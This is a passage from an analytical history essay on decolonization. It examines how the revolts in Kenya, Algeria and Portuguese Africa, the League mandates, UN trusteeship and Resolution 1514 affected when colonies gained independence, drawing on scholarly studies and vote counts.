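Those powers became harder to defend in 1959, when guards at the Hola camp in Kenya beat eleven detainees to death. At a private meeting of Conservative MPs, one asked whether the party should accept responsibility for force reminiscent of Nazi Germany. This is good evidence of moral objection within the governing party, because the speaker had no obvious interest in embarrassing his own side. The same year, an official inquiry described Nyasaland (now Malawi) as a police state for the time being. Macleod, who became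 colonial secretary that October, later said this was when he saw that "the old methods of government in Africa" could not continue.

The revolt may therefore have helped to bring independence even though Britain crushed it. Tanganyika, next door, had no revolt and became independent in December 1961, two years before Kenya. But this doesn't establish that Mau Mau achieved nothing or delayed independence, because Kenya also had a more powerful settler community. Without the revolt, Britain might have handed power to the settlers, as it had largely done in Southern Rhodesia.

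### How France won most of the battles in Algeria

France had held Algeria since the nineteenth century and treated the north as part of France. By 1954, about a million Europeans lived there alongside some nine million Muslims. The London Review of Books (1999) describes Algeria as the keystone of the French empire and says many French people thought giving up their imperial role would be worse than the defeats of 1870–71 and June 1940.

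Muslim Algerians had little chance of gaining power through elections. The Algerian Assembly that France created in 1947 gave the small European electorate as many seats as the much larger Muslim one. According to Paine's *Colonial Institutions and Democracy* (2018), settlers rigged the 1948 elections to keep Arabs from gaining representation. The National Liberation Front (FLN) began its revolt on 1 November 1954.

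France sent conscripts and eventually kept more than 400,000 troops in Algeria, many times the number of guerrillas inside the country. In 1957 paratroopers broke the FLN's network in Algiers, using torture systematically. An electrified fence along the Tunisian border cut off most supplies and reinforcements, and offensives in 1959 and 1960 reduced the guerrillas to small, scattered bands. The army also moved about two million villagers from their homes. Estimates of Algerian deaths start at around 200,000, and the official Algerian figure is 1.5 million. France lost about 25,000 soldiers.

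But France could not turn its victories into peace. The FLN kept an army in Tunisia and Morocco, where France could not attack it without widening the war. After French aircraft bombed the Tunisian village of Sakiet Sidi Youssef in February 1958, Britain and the United States stepped in to mediate. Inside Algeria, France needed a huge garrison for as long as the guerrillas survived.

The garrison took young men out of the workforce while France was rebuilding its industry, and it added to a trade deficit. In January 1958 France had to borrow more than $600 million from the International Monetary Fund, the United States and its European partners. The war was making France more dependent on foreign credit than it had been at the time of Suez.

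### Why France left Algeria

The war also brought down France's system of government. Governments in Paris depended on unstable coalitions, and one fell in April 1958 in a dispute over the mediation after Sakiet. On 13 May settlers and soldiers seized government buildings in Algiers to prevent the next government from negotiating. Charles de Gaulle returned to power with their support and obtained a new constitution that made the president much stronger.

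De Gaulle first announced a large programme of housing, schools and industry for Algeria, but in September 1959 he offered Algerians a choice that included independence. Full integration would have brought the same expensive claims to equal treatment that France faced elsewhere in Africa. Muslim Algerians would also have made up about a sixth of the combined population, which would have changed who governed France, and many people who insisted that Algeria was French did not want that many Algerian voters.

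In December 1960, while de Gaulle was visiting Algeria, crowds of Muslims marched in Algiers and other cities with FLN flags. The marches made it hard to claim that a few terrorists were intimidating a population that wanted to stay French. In a referendum the next month, about three-quarters of voters in metropolitan France supported self-determination for Algeria.

Four generals tried to stop Algeria's move toward independence by seizing Algiers in April 1961. Their revolt collapsed within days, largely because conscripts would not follow them. In *The Last Quarter of an Hour*, Bourdet stressed that the hundreds of thousands of conscripts in Algeria were loyal to the government, but complained that the government made no real effort to purge the rebels among their officers. By then the war threatened the French state as well as its budget, because an army large enough to hold Algeria could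 also overthrow the government.

French intellectuals and former soldiers added to the pressure on the government by exposing torture, and some of them encouraged conscripts to refuse service. De Gaulle told a press conference in April 1961 that decolonization was France's interest and therefore its policy. He had reason to say so, since he wanted to persuade conservatives that he was not surrendering, but his conduct was consistent with the claim. He kept fighting for more than two years after accepting that Algeria might become independent, mainly to improve the terms.

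### What the FLN gained from diplomacy

The FLN could not defeat the French army, so it tried to make the war an international problem. France argued that Algeria was a domestic matter and that the United Nations Charter therefore barred the organization from discussing it. In September 1955 the General Assembly decided by a one-vote margin to put Algeria on its agenda. The French delegation walked out, and the Assembly dropped the item that November. In December 1958 a resolution recognizing the Algerians' right to independence fell just short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Two years later the Assembly recognized their right to self-determination and independence, and in December 1961 it called for negotiations to resume.

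*Decolonization Struggles at the United Nations* (Saeed, 2021) describes these debates as a contest between an anticolonial case and one based on France's civilizing role. Both sides appealed to human rights and development. Saeed argues that the anticolonial case prevailed as more states rallied to the Algerian side. This argument explains what happened in the Assembly better than it explains France's departure, since the Assembly could not compel France to do anything.

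The support nevertheless gave the FLN something to bargain with. The FLN formed a provisional government in September 1958, which Arab states and China soon recognized. *Rethinking the Cold War and Decolonization* (2001) recounts how Nikita Khrushchev publicly embraced its foreign minister, Belkacem Krim, while visiting the United Nations in the autumn of 1960. France's allies now had to consider that a longer war might bring Soviet or Chinese influence into North Africa. Recognition also made it harder for France to negotiate with more accommodating Algerians instead.

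The Toynbee Prize Foundation (2016), in an interview with the historian Jeffrey Byrne, credits Algeria's independence to the combination of guerrilla war and diplomacy. Neither seems likely to have worked alone. France claimed that Algeria was a domestic matter, and without the fighting it would have looked like one. The military defeats of 1959 and 1960 might have finished the FLN if it had not had foreign bases and recognition.

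By continuing to fight, the FLN also gained enough leverage in the negotiations to refuse a smaller state. France wanted to separate the Sahara, with its oil and nuclear test sites, from the rest of Algeria. The FLN refused, and de Gaulle gave way in September 1961. Under the agreement of March 1962, France kept its oil concessions and the temporary use of military bases, but Algeria kept all its territory.

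### Portuguese Africa

Portugal's African wars began in Angola in February 1961, in Guinea in January 1963 and in Mozambique in September 1964. In *African peasants and revolution*, Davidson (1974) called them the largest wars in African history, even counting Algeria's. The guerrillas had little hope of taking the main cities, but they could keep a small, poor country fighting in three places at once. By the early 1970s the wars were taking around two-fifths of the Portuguese state budget. Conscripts could serve for up to four years, and many young men emigrated to avoid being drafted.

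The three wars were going differently. In Guinea the guerrillas controlled much of the countryside, and they declared independence in September 1973. In Angola the guerrillas were divided and had lost ground. But the same officers rotated between the colonies, and many concluded that the army could not win and that the dictatorship would blame them for losing. They overthrew it on 25 April 1974. Some of their grievances concerned pay and promotion, but the wars had caused those too, because the army had run short of regular officers and offered conscripts a quicker way to join them.

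Portugal had no free elections, so the guerrillas could change its policy only through the army, the one institution strong enough to remove the government.

### Which rulers fought to stay

These cases suggest that the ruler mattered as much as the colony. Goldsmith and He (2008), in *Letting Go Without a Fight*, test this statistically using conflicts between imperial states and their colonies during decolonization from 1900 to 1994. They found that democratic imperial states were significantly less likely to go to war with colonies on their way to independence, while the colony's own political system made no significant difference.

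Goldsmith and He trace democracies' tendency to avoid colonial wars mainly to institutional limits on what a head of government can do alone, such as the need for a legislature's consent. Political competition and mass participation seem to have mattered less. If this is right, democracies avoided these wars more because someone could block the government's decision to fight than because voters disliked them.

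Portugal fits the argument about limits on the executive well, since Paine's data give Salazar's dictatorship the lowest possible score for such constraints. Algeria is a poor fit. France had the highest score from 1947 to 1957, which includes the years when it sent conscripts to Algeria, and it left under a president who faced fewer constraints. Paine cites Hendrik Spruyt's explanation that weak governments and undisciplined parties let settlers and soldiers obstruct policy. The limits that can prevent a war can also prevent a withdrawal. Goldsmith and He's finding is about averages, so one exception does not refute it. But because there were only a few large empires, dozens of colonies may provide only a handful of independent tests of how a colonial power's institutions affected its conduct.

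Goldsmith and He also find that war was more likely when a colony's power came closer to its ruler's. This makes sense because a tiny colony cannot mount a serious revolt, while the people of a stronger one may think they can win. They find that declining empires were less likely to fight, though the Dutch and French wars to recover Indonesia and Vietnam were exceptions.

In *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, David Strang (2012) uses event-history analysis, which estimates how conditions change the chance that something will happen in a given year if it has not happened already. He argues that democracies found colonial nationalism hard to resist because the more rights citizens gained at home, the harder it was to explain why colonial subjects lacked them. Britain and France would not make the colonized full members of the nation, but they also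 found it distasteful to crush movements that had copied Western models.

Britain usually gave a colony its own legislature, which could gradually take over without changing who governed Britain. In the Gold Coast, each concession brought the colony closer to self-government. France gave its subjects some representation in Paris, so granting them equality would have directly affected French politics. There was much less room in Algeria for a compromise between European control and full equality.

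In *Mass Franchise Expansion after 1945*, Lee and Paine (2024) agree that democratic rulers usually conceded more readily, and find that concessions tended to come earlier under left-wing governments. Algeria is again an exception, since the prime minister who sent the conscripts, Guy Mollet, was a Socialist. Lee and Paine argue that settlers and authoritarian rulers resisted majority rule because it threatened their income and social position, and that this resistance provoked revolts.

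### Settlers and land

Paine's evidence on settlers helps explain why some democracies fought anyway. He counts a territory as a settler colony if Europeans ever made up more than 5 per cent of its population. Among 43 African countries between 1955 and 1970, about 26 per cent of the population in settler colonies could legally vote, compared with 70 per cent in the others. All six African settler colonies in his data had a major liberation war: Algeria, Angola, Namibia, South Africa, Tunisia and Zimbabwe.

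Six is a small number, and Tunisia's conflict was much smaller than Algeria's. Kenya, Mozambique and Guinea also had wars without reaching the 5 per cent threshold. But the pattern does not depend only on Paine's choice of threshold, because he gets similar results for voting when he uses the European share of the population instead.

His explanation is that settlers could not take their land with them, and a majority government could easily redistribute it. They therefore had much more to lose than officials or traders, who could go home or carry on their business under the new government.

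| Territory | Europeans, % of population | Land taken for Europeans, % | Europeans' share of cultivable land, % | Majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 20 | 87 | 61 | 1994 |
| Algeria (without the Sahara) | 11 | 34 | 27 | 1962 |
| Southern Rhodesia | 6 | 50 | 58 | 1980 |
| Kenya | 1 | 7 | 25 | 1963 |

The land figures in the table are Paine's. Kenya's settlers held a quarter of the cultivable land, which was enough to provoke a revolt, but there were too few of them to govern without British troops. Southern Rhodesia's settlers had their own government and army, so they could keep fighting after Britain decided to leave.

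### Why a simple comparison understates what force achieved

Wars broke out mainly where rulers had refused to leave, so the colonies that fought were the hardest cases from the start. Suppose a colony without settlers would gain independence five years after its people demanded it, while a settler colony would wait thirty years if nobody fought and fifteen if its people revolted. Revolt would then bring the settler colony independence fifteen years sooner. But someone comparing only what happened would see the peaceful colony gain independence after five years and the rebellious one after fifteen, and might conclude that revolt caused a ten-year delay.

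The figures are invented, but real cases raise the same problem. To measure what a revolt achieved, we need to know what would have happened in the same colony without it. Comparing colonies with similar settler populations helps, though they still differ in other ways. Paine reports that in another study he used the suitability of land for large-scale European farming to predict where settlers would go. Because the land's suitability came before the politics, this helps show whether settlers caused resistance to majority rule, but not whether revolt overcame that resistance.

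Other kinds of selection can make force look more effective than it was, because people are more likely to revolt when they expect to win or when a neighbouring country offers them bases. Conversely, the threat of violence may explain some of the success of negotiation, since rulers may concede to avoid a revolt.

Force also affected who benefited from independence. In Cameroon, France fought a nationalist party, the UPC, and in 1960 handed power to the party's opponents. In Kenya, many Mau Mau veterans never recovered their land, and the new government borrowed to buy out European farmers. In Algeria, most Europeans fled in 1962, and Algerians took over their farms. *Liberation Wars as Critical Junctures* (Chlouba, 2022) finds that inequality is substantially lower in former colonies that won independence through wars that settlers did not lead. Chlouba suggests that military victory destroyed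 the settlers' property rights, which a negotiated settlement would usually have protected.

Paine points to political harm from armed revolt. In Algeria and Zimbabwe, war brought to power men whose main skill was using force, and both governments soon suppressed opposition. But Ghana became a one-party state in 1964 after a peaceful transfer of power, so war alone does not explain dictatorship.

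### Whether one colony's war bought another's peaceful exit

In The Spectator's *Trouble in Africa* (1964), Macleod admitted that he had deliberately sped up independence, and argued that any slower policy would have led to "terrible bloodshed". He pointed to the small island of Cyprus, which Britain had failed to hold even with an enormous force, and to Algeria, which de Gaulle had been unable to contain. If he was right, the revolts in Cyprus and Algeria helped bring about independence in places such as Tanganyika.

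Macleod was defending his record against Lord Salisbury, a Conservative critic, so his account needs support from earlier evidence. The Spectator's editorial *France Francaise* offers some support. Published in April 1961, while Macleod was still colonial secretary, it said that every piece of news from Algeria justified his policies. Before taking the post, he had also written to Macmillan that white minorities would be safer if Britain avoided unreasonable delay. But that letter, as Bogdanor describes it, was about African goodwill rather than Algeria.

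Peaceful independence could also spread from one colony to another. Macleod said that once Britain had given independence to West Africa, it could not deny it to East Africa just because white settlers lived there. A reviewer in The Spectator (1964) thought the decision on the Gold Coast (now Ghana) had made independence in East and Central Africa only a matter of time. Ghana's example and Algeria's war pushed British ministers in the same direction at the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

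A colonial war could also make rulers resist harder elsewhere. A reviewer in The Spectator (1958) reported that many French people blamed the loss of Indochina, Morocco and Tunisia on badly timed concessions and wanted to use force in Algeria. The Vietnamese victory of 1954 encouraged France to compromise in Tunisia, but it also left many French officers determined never to lose such a war again.

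The best evidence that one colony's war helped another would be cabinet papers, written before the decision to leave, that show ministers planning to stay and then citing a war elsewhere as their reason to go. Troop movements could also help, since a government that has sent its reserves to one colony cannot use them to threaten another. France conceded independence to Morocco and Tunisia in March 1956, just as it was preparing to send many more men to Algeria. Researchers could test statistically whether quiet colonies became independent sooner after a costly war elsewhere in their own empire than similar colonies in other empires did.

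Portugal's island colonies are the clearest case. São Tomé and Príncipe had no guerrilla war, and the fighting in Guinea never reached Cape Verde, though the same party claimed both territories. Until 1974 the Portuguese government insisted that all its colonies were permanent parts of Portugal. The wars on the African mainland led Portuguese officers to overthrow that government, and both island groups became independent in July 1975.

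## Whether international supervision led to statehood

São Tomé and Cape Verde gained from pressure that other people had put on Portugal. Supporters of international supervision hoped to apply such pressure without a war. The League of Nations, from the early 1920s, and the United Nations, after 1945, supervised the government of a small group of territories whose rulers had promised to act for the inhabitants' benefit. Neighbouring colonies often had the same rulers without the same supervision, so comparing the two groups gives a rough test of whether supervision led to statehood.

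### How the mandates worked

At the end of the First World War, the Allies held Germany's colonies and the Arab provinces of the Ottoman Empire. The historian Susan Pedersen told Shenk in *Booked* that the powers occupying the German colonies all wanted to annex them, but that American opposition and revolts against colonial rule around the world made this impossible. The compromise was the mandate, under which the conqueror governed the territory and the League of Nations supervised. Seven powers held fourteen mandates.

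The rules are in the United Nations' *Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations*, a reprint of part of the League's founding treaty. They described the inhabitants as "peoples not yet able to stand by themselves" and divided the territories into three classes:

- Class A covered the former Ottoman lands. The League provisionally recognized them as independent nations, which would take advice and assistance from the ruling power until they could stand alone.
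- Class B covered most of Germany's African colonies. The ruling power governed directly, but it had to suppress abuses such as the slave trade, respect freedom of conscience and let all League members trade on equal terms.
- Class C covered South West Africa and Germany's Pacific islands. The ruling power could govern them as part of its own territory, with safeguards for the inhabitants.

Only the terms for class A mentioned independence, and even they contained no date and no test of readiness.

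Each ruling power sent the League an annual report. The Permanent Mandates Commission, made up mostly of former colonial officials, examined the reports and advised the League's Council. Inhabitants could petition the commission, but only through the government they were complaining about. The commission could not visit the territories or hear petitioners in person, and the League could not force a ruling power to change its policy.

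Petitions achieved little in Western Samoa, which New Zealand governed under a class C mandate. In the Toynbee Prize Foundation's *Guarding Empire, Mandating Statehood* (2015), Pedersen says Western Samoa had representative institutions, a working economy and almost universal literacy. About 90 per cent of Samoan men signed petitions for self-government. The commission sided with New Zealand, which banished Olaf Nelson, a merchant who had helped lead the movement. Pedersen attributes the commission's decision to racial thinking, since its members sincerely believed that Samoans needed protection rather than rights. The League had made self-government depend on readiness, but the commission that judged readiness could ignore the evidence for it.

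### Pedersen on publicity

Pedersen concludes that the ruling powers generally did not govern mandates better than colonies. She argues that the system mattered because it made them justify their rule to other governments and the press. The ruling powers had expected the publicity to show how well they governed. But when people in South West Africa, Syria and Western Samoa rose up or organized against their new rulers, the League had to investigate, and the complaints became known around the world.

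Publicity seems to have worked best when a powerful state had a selfish reason to use it. Germany made the publicity more damaging after it joined the League in 1926. It had little hope of recovering its colonies, so it tried to stop anyone else from profiting from them. Its diplomats insisted that the ruling powers were not sovereign in the mandates and should make them independent as soon as possible. In private, they admitted that they would argue differently if Germany still had colonies. After Germany left, the League stopped discussing the commission's reports in its full Assembly, and supervision became largely routine.

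Pedersen goes further and suggests that the empires lost their legitimacy in the League years, although it took another war and many anticolonial struggles to end them. She argues that governments learned in Syria, South West Africa and Palestine that they could win militarily and still lose diplomatically. She may be right about opinion, but the shift in opinion was slow to affect policy. In April 1946 the League's Assembly expressed satisfaction with the mandates system in its *Resolution on Mandates*. By then, after a quarter of a century, no class B or class C mandate had become independent.

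### Iraq in 1932

Iraq was the only mandate to become an independent state under the League, according to the Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*. Britain announced in November 1929 that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. Dependencies had usually had to fight for independence, and *The Proposed Termination of the Iraq Mandate* called it an "unusual spectacle" for a great power to be trying to convince sceptical outsiders that its dependency was ready.

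The Mandates Commission had good reason to be sceptical, because British-dominated companies would still control Iraq's oil and the Royal Air Force would keep its airfields there. Iraqi leaders understood that this was the only independence on offer and helped Britain win the League's consent. France and Italy agreed once they were sure of their share of the oil. In 1941 a coup brought a government hostile to Britain to power, and British forces invaded and removed it.

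Supervision helped Iraq become a state because Britain wanted to escape scrutiny in Geneva, and could do so by giving up its formal authority while keeping what it valued most. The supervisors themselves tried to delay independence. Statehood still had some value for Iraqis. Officers overthrew the pro-British monarchy in 1958, and the last British airmen left the following year.

### What trusteeship added

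The founders of the United Nations replaced the mandates with a trusteeship system. *Chapter XII* of the United Nations Charter set up the system to promote the inhabitants' progress toward "self-government or independence", taking account of local circumstances and their freely expressed wishes. Colonial powers promised less to the people of ordinary colonies. Under *Chapter XI*, they undertook to develop self-government, but the text did not mention independence, and they had only to send in statistics and similar information.

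Ten former mandates and Italian Somaliland became the eleven trust territories. The United Nations' *Chapter XIII* divided seats on the supervising Trusteeship Council equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. Critics of empire, including the Soviet Union, could therefore question colonial officials directly. But the council decided by majority vote, so the administering states could block any proposal by voting together.

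Unlike the Mandates Commission, the council could send missions to the territories, and one visited each territory about every three years. The United Nations' *Article 87*, an official record of how the system worked in the mid-1950s, reports that the 1955 mission to British and French Togoland received more than 200,000 communications. Most contained slogans and opinions about whether the two territories should unite and what should happen to the British one. The mission passed on fewer than 100 for circulation as petitions.

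A more serious weakness, seen in the French Cameroons, was that a government could undermine a complaint by banning the organization that made it. France had dissolved several political organizations there, and the 1955 mission refused to accept communications that came through them. About 35,000 communications from the Cameroons piled up, mostly in large packages, and the United Nations' own letters to the banned organizations came back undelivered. When a committee considered petitions that these organizations had sent, it voted to omit its usual references to the petitioners and to note the French government's observations instead.

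Over four sessions in those years, the council also received fourteen requests to speak in person and granted six. A later volume of the United Nations' *Article 87* records a Soviet complaint in 1961 that the examination of petitions had become "a mere formality" that often consisted of referring the petitioner to the administering government's reply. The Soviet Union had its own reasons to embarrass colonial powers, but the council had left many grievances unsettled. When the French Cameroons became independent in January 1960, the council closed 95 individual petitions without further action.

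A hearing could be useful to a nationalist movement even if the council did nothing about the complaint. Julius Nyerere addressed the council in New York in 1955, soon after helping to found Tanganyika's main nationalist party. Kenyan nationalists had no right to a hearing, because Kenya was an ordinary colony.

### Trust territories and their neighbours

| Ruler | Trust territory | Independence | Neighbouring colony or protectorate | Independence |
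|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Tanganyika | December 1961 | Uganda | October 1962 |
| Britain | Tanganyika | December 1961 | Kenya | December 1963 |
| France | French Togoland | April 1960 | Dahomey (now Benin) | August 1960 |
| Belgium | Ruanda-Urundi | July 1962 | Belgian Congo | June 1960 |
| Australia | New Guinea | September 1975 | Papua | September 1975 |

Tanganyika became independent two years before Kenya, but Kenya's settlers could account for the whole gap. Uganda is a better comparison because, like Tanganyika, it had few settlers. It became independent only ten months after Tanganyika, and a dispute over the position of the kingdom of Buganda within Uganda partly caused that delay.

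However, this comparison may leave out indirect benefits of supervision. Between the wars, Europeans could not be sure that Britain would keep Tanganyika, so its mandate status may have discouraged them from settling there. If it did, supervision left fewer settlers to resist majority rule later. Concessions in a trust territory could also be hard to refuse in a neighbouring colony. If so, supervision also helped the neighbour gain independence early, and comparing the two territories would understate its effect.

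Ruanda-Urundi counts against the claim that supervision generally sped up independence, since it became independent two years after the unsupervised Congo. Violence between Hutu and Tutsi broke out there in 1959, and in December 1960 the General Assembly asked Belgium to postpone elections planned for the following month. As in Iraq, the supervisors wanted to move more slowly than the ruling power. Judging by these dates, trusteeship brought independence forward by months at most, and in one case may have delayed it.

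### A date fixed in advance

Italian Somaliland differed from the other trust territories because its trusteeship agreement required independence after ten years. Italy had lost the colony in the war and renounced it in the peace treaty of 1947. The victors could not agree on what to do with it, so they left the decision to the General Assembly, which returned it to Italy in 1950 on this condition. Italy had to accept because it had no other way of getting the territory back.

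The agreement set a deadline of December 1960, so Italy could not postpone independence by finding the Somalis unready. Somalia became independent on 1 July, five months early. It was one of the poorest countries in Africa and had few graduates, so it would probably have failed most of the tests of readiness that colonial officials applied elsewhere. That December, the General Assembly extended the same reasoning to all colonies, declaring in Resolution 1514 that lack of preparation must never be a pretext for delaying independence.

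The date also affected British Somaliland, a protectorate whose politicians wanted to unite with their neighbours. Britain hurried its withdrawal. The protectorate became independent on 26 June 1960 and joined Somalia five days later. This is probably the clearest case of supervision bringing independence forward, although the United Nations did not supervise British Somaliland itself.

### South West Africa

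The Charter allowed a mandate to become a trust territory only if its ruler agreed to the terms. In 1946 South Africa asked the United Nations for permission to annex South West Africa. When the General Assembly refused, South Africa declined to negotiate a trusteeship agreement and soon stopped sending reports.

The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa still had to accept international supervision of South West Africa, now Namibia, under the old mandate, but did not have to place it under trusteeship. South Africa refused supervision. The General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the court advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence in the territory was illegal. Namibia became independent only in 1990, after a guerrilla war and a deal to withdraw Cuban troops from Angola.

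Western Samoa and Nauru had also been class C mandates, and they became independent in 1962 and 1968. The League had given all three peoples the same legal promise, so the promise cannot explain why Namibians waited more than twenty years longer. South Africa had white settlers and mines to protect, and for decades no great power was willing to make it leave.

South Africa's refusal also makes it harder to judge how supervision affected the trust territories. Rulers entered the system voluntarily, and those that expected to hold a territory forever had the strongest reason to stay out. If trust territories did become independent somewhat early, this may be partly because their rulers were already more willing to leave.

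### What the last years of colonial rule suggest about preparation

The mandates and trusteeships were both based on the assumption that a guardian could gradually prepare a people for self-government. *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine, 2017) provides evidence about when this preparation took place. It covers countries that became independent from western European powers between 1945 and 1989, and uses an index of electoral democracy that runs from 0 to 1. The countries' average score rose from 0.151 five years before independence to 0.295 at independence, then slipped to 0.276 over the next ten years.

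Most of the improvement came during colonial autonomy, when local leaders ran internal affairs and the colonial power kept control of defence and foreign policy. Ghana had this arrangement from 1954 to 1957. To isolate the effect of autonomy, Lee and Paine compared each territory with itself over time and removed changes that affected all territories in the same year. They estimate that autonomy raised the score by about 0.03 in its first year. Because most of a year's score carries over to the next, the gain would build up to 0.33 if autonomy lasted indefinitely. By these estimates, three years of autonomy would add about 0.08.

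A colonial power might have granted autonomy only once a colony was becoming more democratic, so Lee and Paine looked separately at colonies where events elsewhere largely determined the date of independence, including thirteen French African colonies that all became independent in 1960 and sixteen minor colonies whose ruler was mainly reacting to a larger neighbour. They found much the same pattern in these colonies. The pattern disappeared in eight countries where guerrillas took power after a major war.

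The scores rose mostly when the ruler was about to leave and let people elect a government with real powers. If decades of tutelage had been preparing people for democracy, the scores should have risen gradually. The low earlier scores therefore reflect the powers colonial governments had withheld and are very little evidence of how well their subjects could have governed. Samoans in the 1920s might have had a high score if New Zealand had let them govern themselves.

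Lee and Paine found no systematic change in civil war, government revenue or income per person when colonies became independent. This is evidence against colonial officials' predictions that leaving too soon would cause chaos, though the estimates for civil war are imprecise. The results help assess how much preparation for independence mattered, but they can't show whether international supervision made rulers provide it, because Lee and Paine did not compare trust territories with other colonies.

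### Whether a guardian's promise was enough

A guardian's promise seems to have achieved little until someone could impose consequences for breaking it. The powers that ruled the class B and class C mandates held them under a "sacred trust" for a quarter of a century without giving up any. They left most of these territories in the 1950s and 1960s, when colonial rule was ending almost everywhere, with or without international supervision.

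Western Samoa is the best evidence that a change of belief led to statehood. New Zealand could have held it as easily in 1962 as when it banished Nelson, and Pedersen thinks new possibilities opened only once racial language was discredited. But Samoans had kept demanding self-government, and by then New Zealand also had to answer to the United Nations.

The Philippines had no international supervisor. In 1934 the United States Congress promised independence after a ten-year transition, and the country became independent on schedule, on 4 July 1946, despite the Japanese occupation. The promise had support from American farmers who wanted tariffs on Philippine sugar and coconut oil, and from labour unions that wanted to keep Filipino workers out. Both groups would have lost something if Congress had broken it.

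## Whether the United Nations majority and Resolution 1514 sped up independence

The trusteeship system covered only eleven territories, but any member could raise the subject of any colony in the General Assembly. A newly independent country usually joined the United Nations within months, and its vote in the Assembly counted as much as Britain's. Most new members voted against the remaining empires. This let countries too poor and weak to pressure a great power in any other way make its next colony harder to keep.

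The Assembly cannot order a colonial power to leave, because most of its resolutions are only recommendations. Losing votes there still hurt Britain, because an outvoted government needs friends to speak for it, and Britain's friends also wanted the goodwill of African and Asian states. In November 1960 Sir Patrick Dean, Britain's ambassador to the United Nations, complained privately that the Canadian and Swedish governments wanted to be "all things to all men" and that their delegations were extremely anxious not to offend Africans and Asians (quoted in Hanzawa 2003, *An Invisible Surrender*).

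Suppose a government would give up an island once 25 United Nations members voted against it, a naval base once 30 did, and a settler colony once 50 did. With 29 members voting against it, the government gives up the island. The island then joins the United Nations and casts the thirtieth vote, so the government gives up the base too. The base also becomes a member, but 31 votes are too few to make the government leave the settler colony.

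### From Bandung to the admissions of 1960

In April 1955, 29 African and Asian governments met at Bandung in Indonesia. Several had joined American alliances, China was communist, and Ceylon's prime minister wanted the conference to condemn Soviet rule in eastern Europe as another form of colonialism. Despite these differences, the delegates agreed to call colonialism "in all its manifestations" an evil that should speedily end, wording that each side could interpret in its own way. Basu Mellish, in *UN Resolution 1514*, argues that post-colonial states developed a new idea of sovereignty at meetings like this one and later made it a general norm, whereas in the usual account sovereignty simply spread outward from Europe.

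Only seventeen of the governments at Bandung belonged to the United Nations. The superpowers had been blocking each other's candidates for years, but in December 1955 they agreed to admit sixteen states at once. This did little to strengthen the African and Asian states that voted together against colonial rule, which became known as the Afro-Asian bloc. Only six of the new members were Asian or African (Cambodia, Ceylon, Jordan, Laos, Libya and Nepal), and the agreement also admitted Portugal and Spain, which both had colonies in Africa.

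| Date | UN members | African and Asian members | Share | Two-thirds of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | 51 | 11 | 22% | 34 |
| April 1955 | 60 | 17 | 28% | 40 |
| End of 1955 | 76 | 23 | 30% | 51 |
| End of 1959 | 82 | 29 | 35% | 55 |
| End of 1960 | 99 | 46 | 46% | 66 |

These figures leave out South Africa, Israel and China (then represented by the Nationalist government on Taiwan) because none of the three acted with the bloc. They include Turkey and Cyprus, which sponsored Resolution 1514.

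Under the United Nations Charter, the Assembly decides important questions by two-thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. The African and Asian states never came near that share, and even at the end of 1960 they made up slightly less than half of the members. The Soviet Union and its allies had nine more votes. If every member had voted, the two groups together would have needed eleven others, most likely from Latin America. But blocking a resolution takes only a little over a third of the votes, and by the end of 1957 the African and Asian members could do that alone if they voted together. The admission of seventeen states in 1960, sixteen of them African, gave other governments much more reason to seek the group's support.

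### How the declaration came about

Nikita Khrushchev proposed a declaration on colonialism in his address to the Assembly on 23 September 1960. He said that more than 100 million people still lived under colonial oppression, according to *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples*, a chapter of the United Nations yearbook for 1960. His draft demanded complete independence for all colonies "forthwith" and an end to colonial possessions and leased areas in other countries' territory.

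The British treated the proposal as Cold War propaganda, and Macmillan told the Assembly that words like "colonialism" were slang there. Meanwhile, African and Asian delegates were writing their own text. Tunisia's representative later explained that former colonies had a duty to lead on the issue and wanted to keep it out of the contest between East and West. Hanzawa found that the delegates worked so discreetly that the British mission failed to notice. The Americans had learned the draft's rough contents from the Japanese in October but apparently did not tell the British. When the cabinet in London saw the text on 25 November, ministers thought it "wholly unacceptable" and heard that they probably could not even modify it.

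Cambodia introduced the draft three days later on behalf of 26 countries. The number of sponsors rose to 43 and included all seventeen of that year's new members. The draft called for a "speedy and unconditional end" to colonialism and had seven clauses:

1. Subjecting a people to foreign domination denies them fundamental human rights and violates the Charter.
2. All peoples have the right to self-determination.
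3. Lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation must never serve as a pretext for delay.
4. All armed action and repression against dependent peoples must stop.
5. Colonial powers must take immediate steps to transfer all power, without conditions, in every territory that is not yet independent.
6. Any attempt to disrupt a country's national unity and territorial integrity is incompatible with the Charter.
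7. All states must respect the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and this declaration, and keep out of one another's internal affairs.

The Charter had named independence as a goal only for trust territories. The fifth clause of Resolution 1514 extended that goal to all colonies and called for the transfer of power to begin at once.

The sixth clause protected the borders that colonial powers had drawn. *Self-Determination during the Cold War* (Kattan 2016) argues that the United Nations turned against partition in 1958, when the Assembly opposed British proposals to divide Cyprus. Governments with territorial claims also thought the clause could help them. Guatemala, which claimed British Honduras (now Belize), proposed an amendment stating that self-determination could not impair a state's right to recover territory. It withdrew the amendment when Indonesia, which claimed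 Dutch New Guinea, said the clause already covered the point.

The Assembly rejected the demands in Khrushchev's draft by 35 votes to 32, with 30 abstentions. A Soviet amendment to the African and Asian draft, which would have set the end of 1961 as the deadline for every colony's independence, failed by 47 votes to 29. Most members evidently preferred to call for "immediate steps", although a colonial power could always claim to be taking them. A Soviet proposal to review progress at the next session won a majority, 41 to 35, but failed because it needed two-thirds.

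### Who abstained, and why

On 14 December 1960 the Assembly adopted the declaration as Resolution 1514, by 89 votes to 0. Nine members abstained: Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except the Dominican Republic administered dependent territories, so abstaining was mostly a way for colonial governments to avoid a commitment without publicly defending colonial rule.

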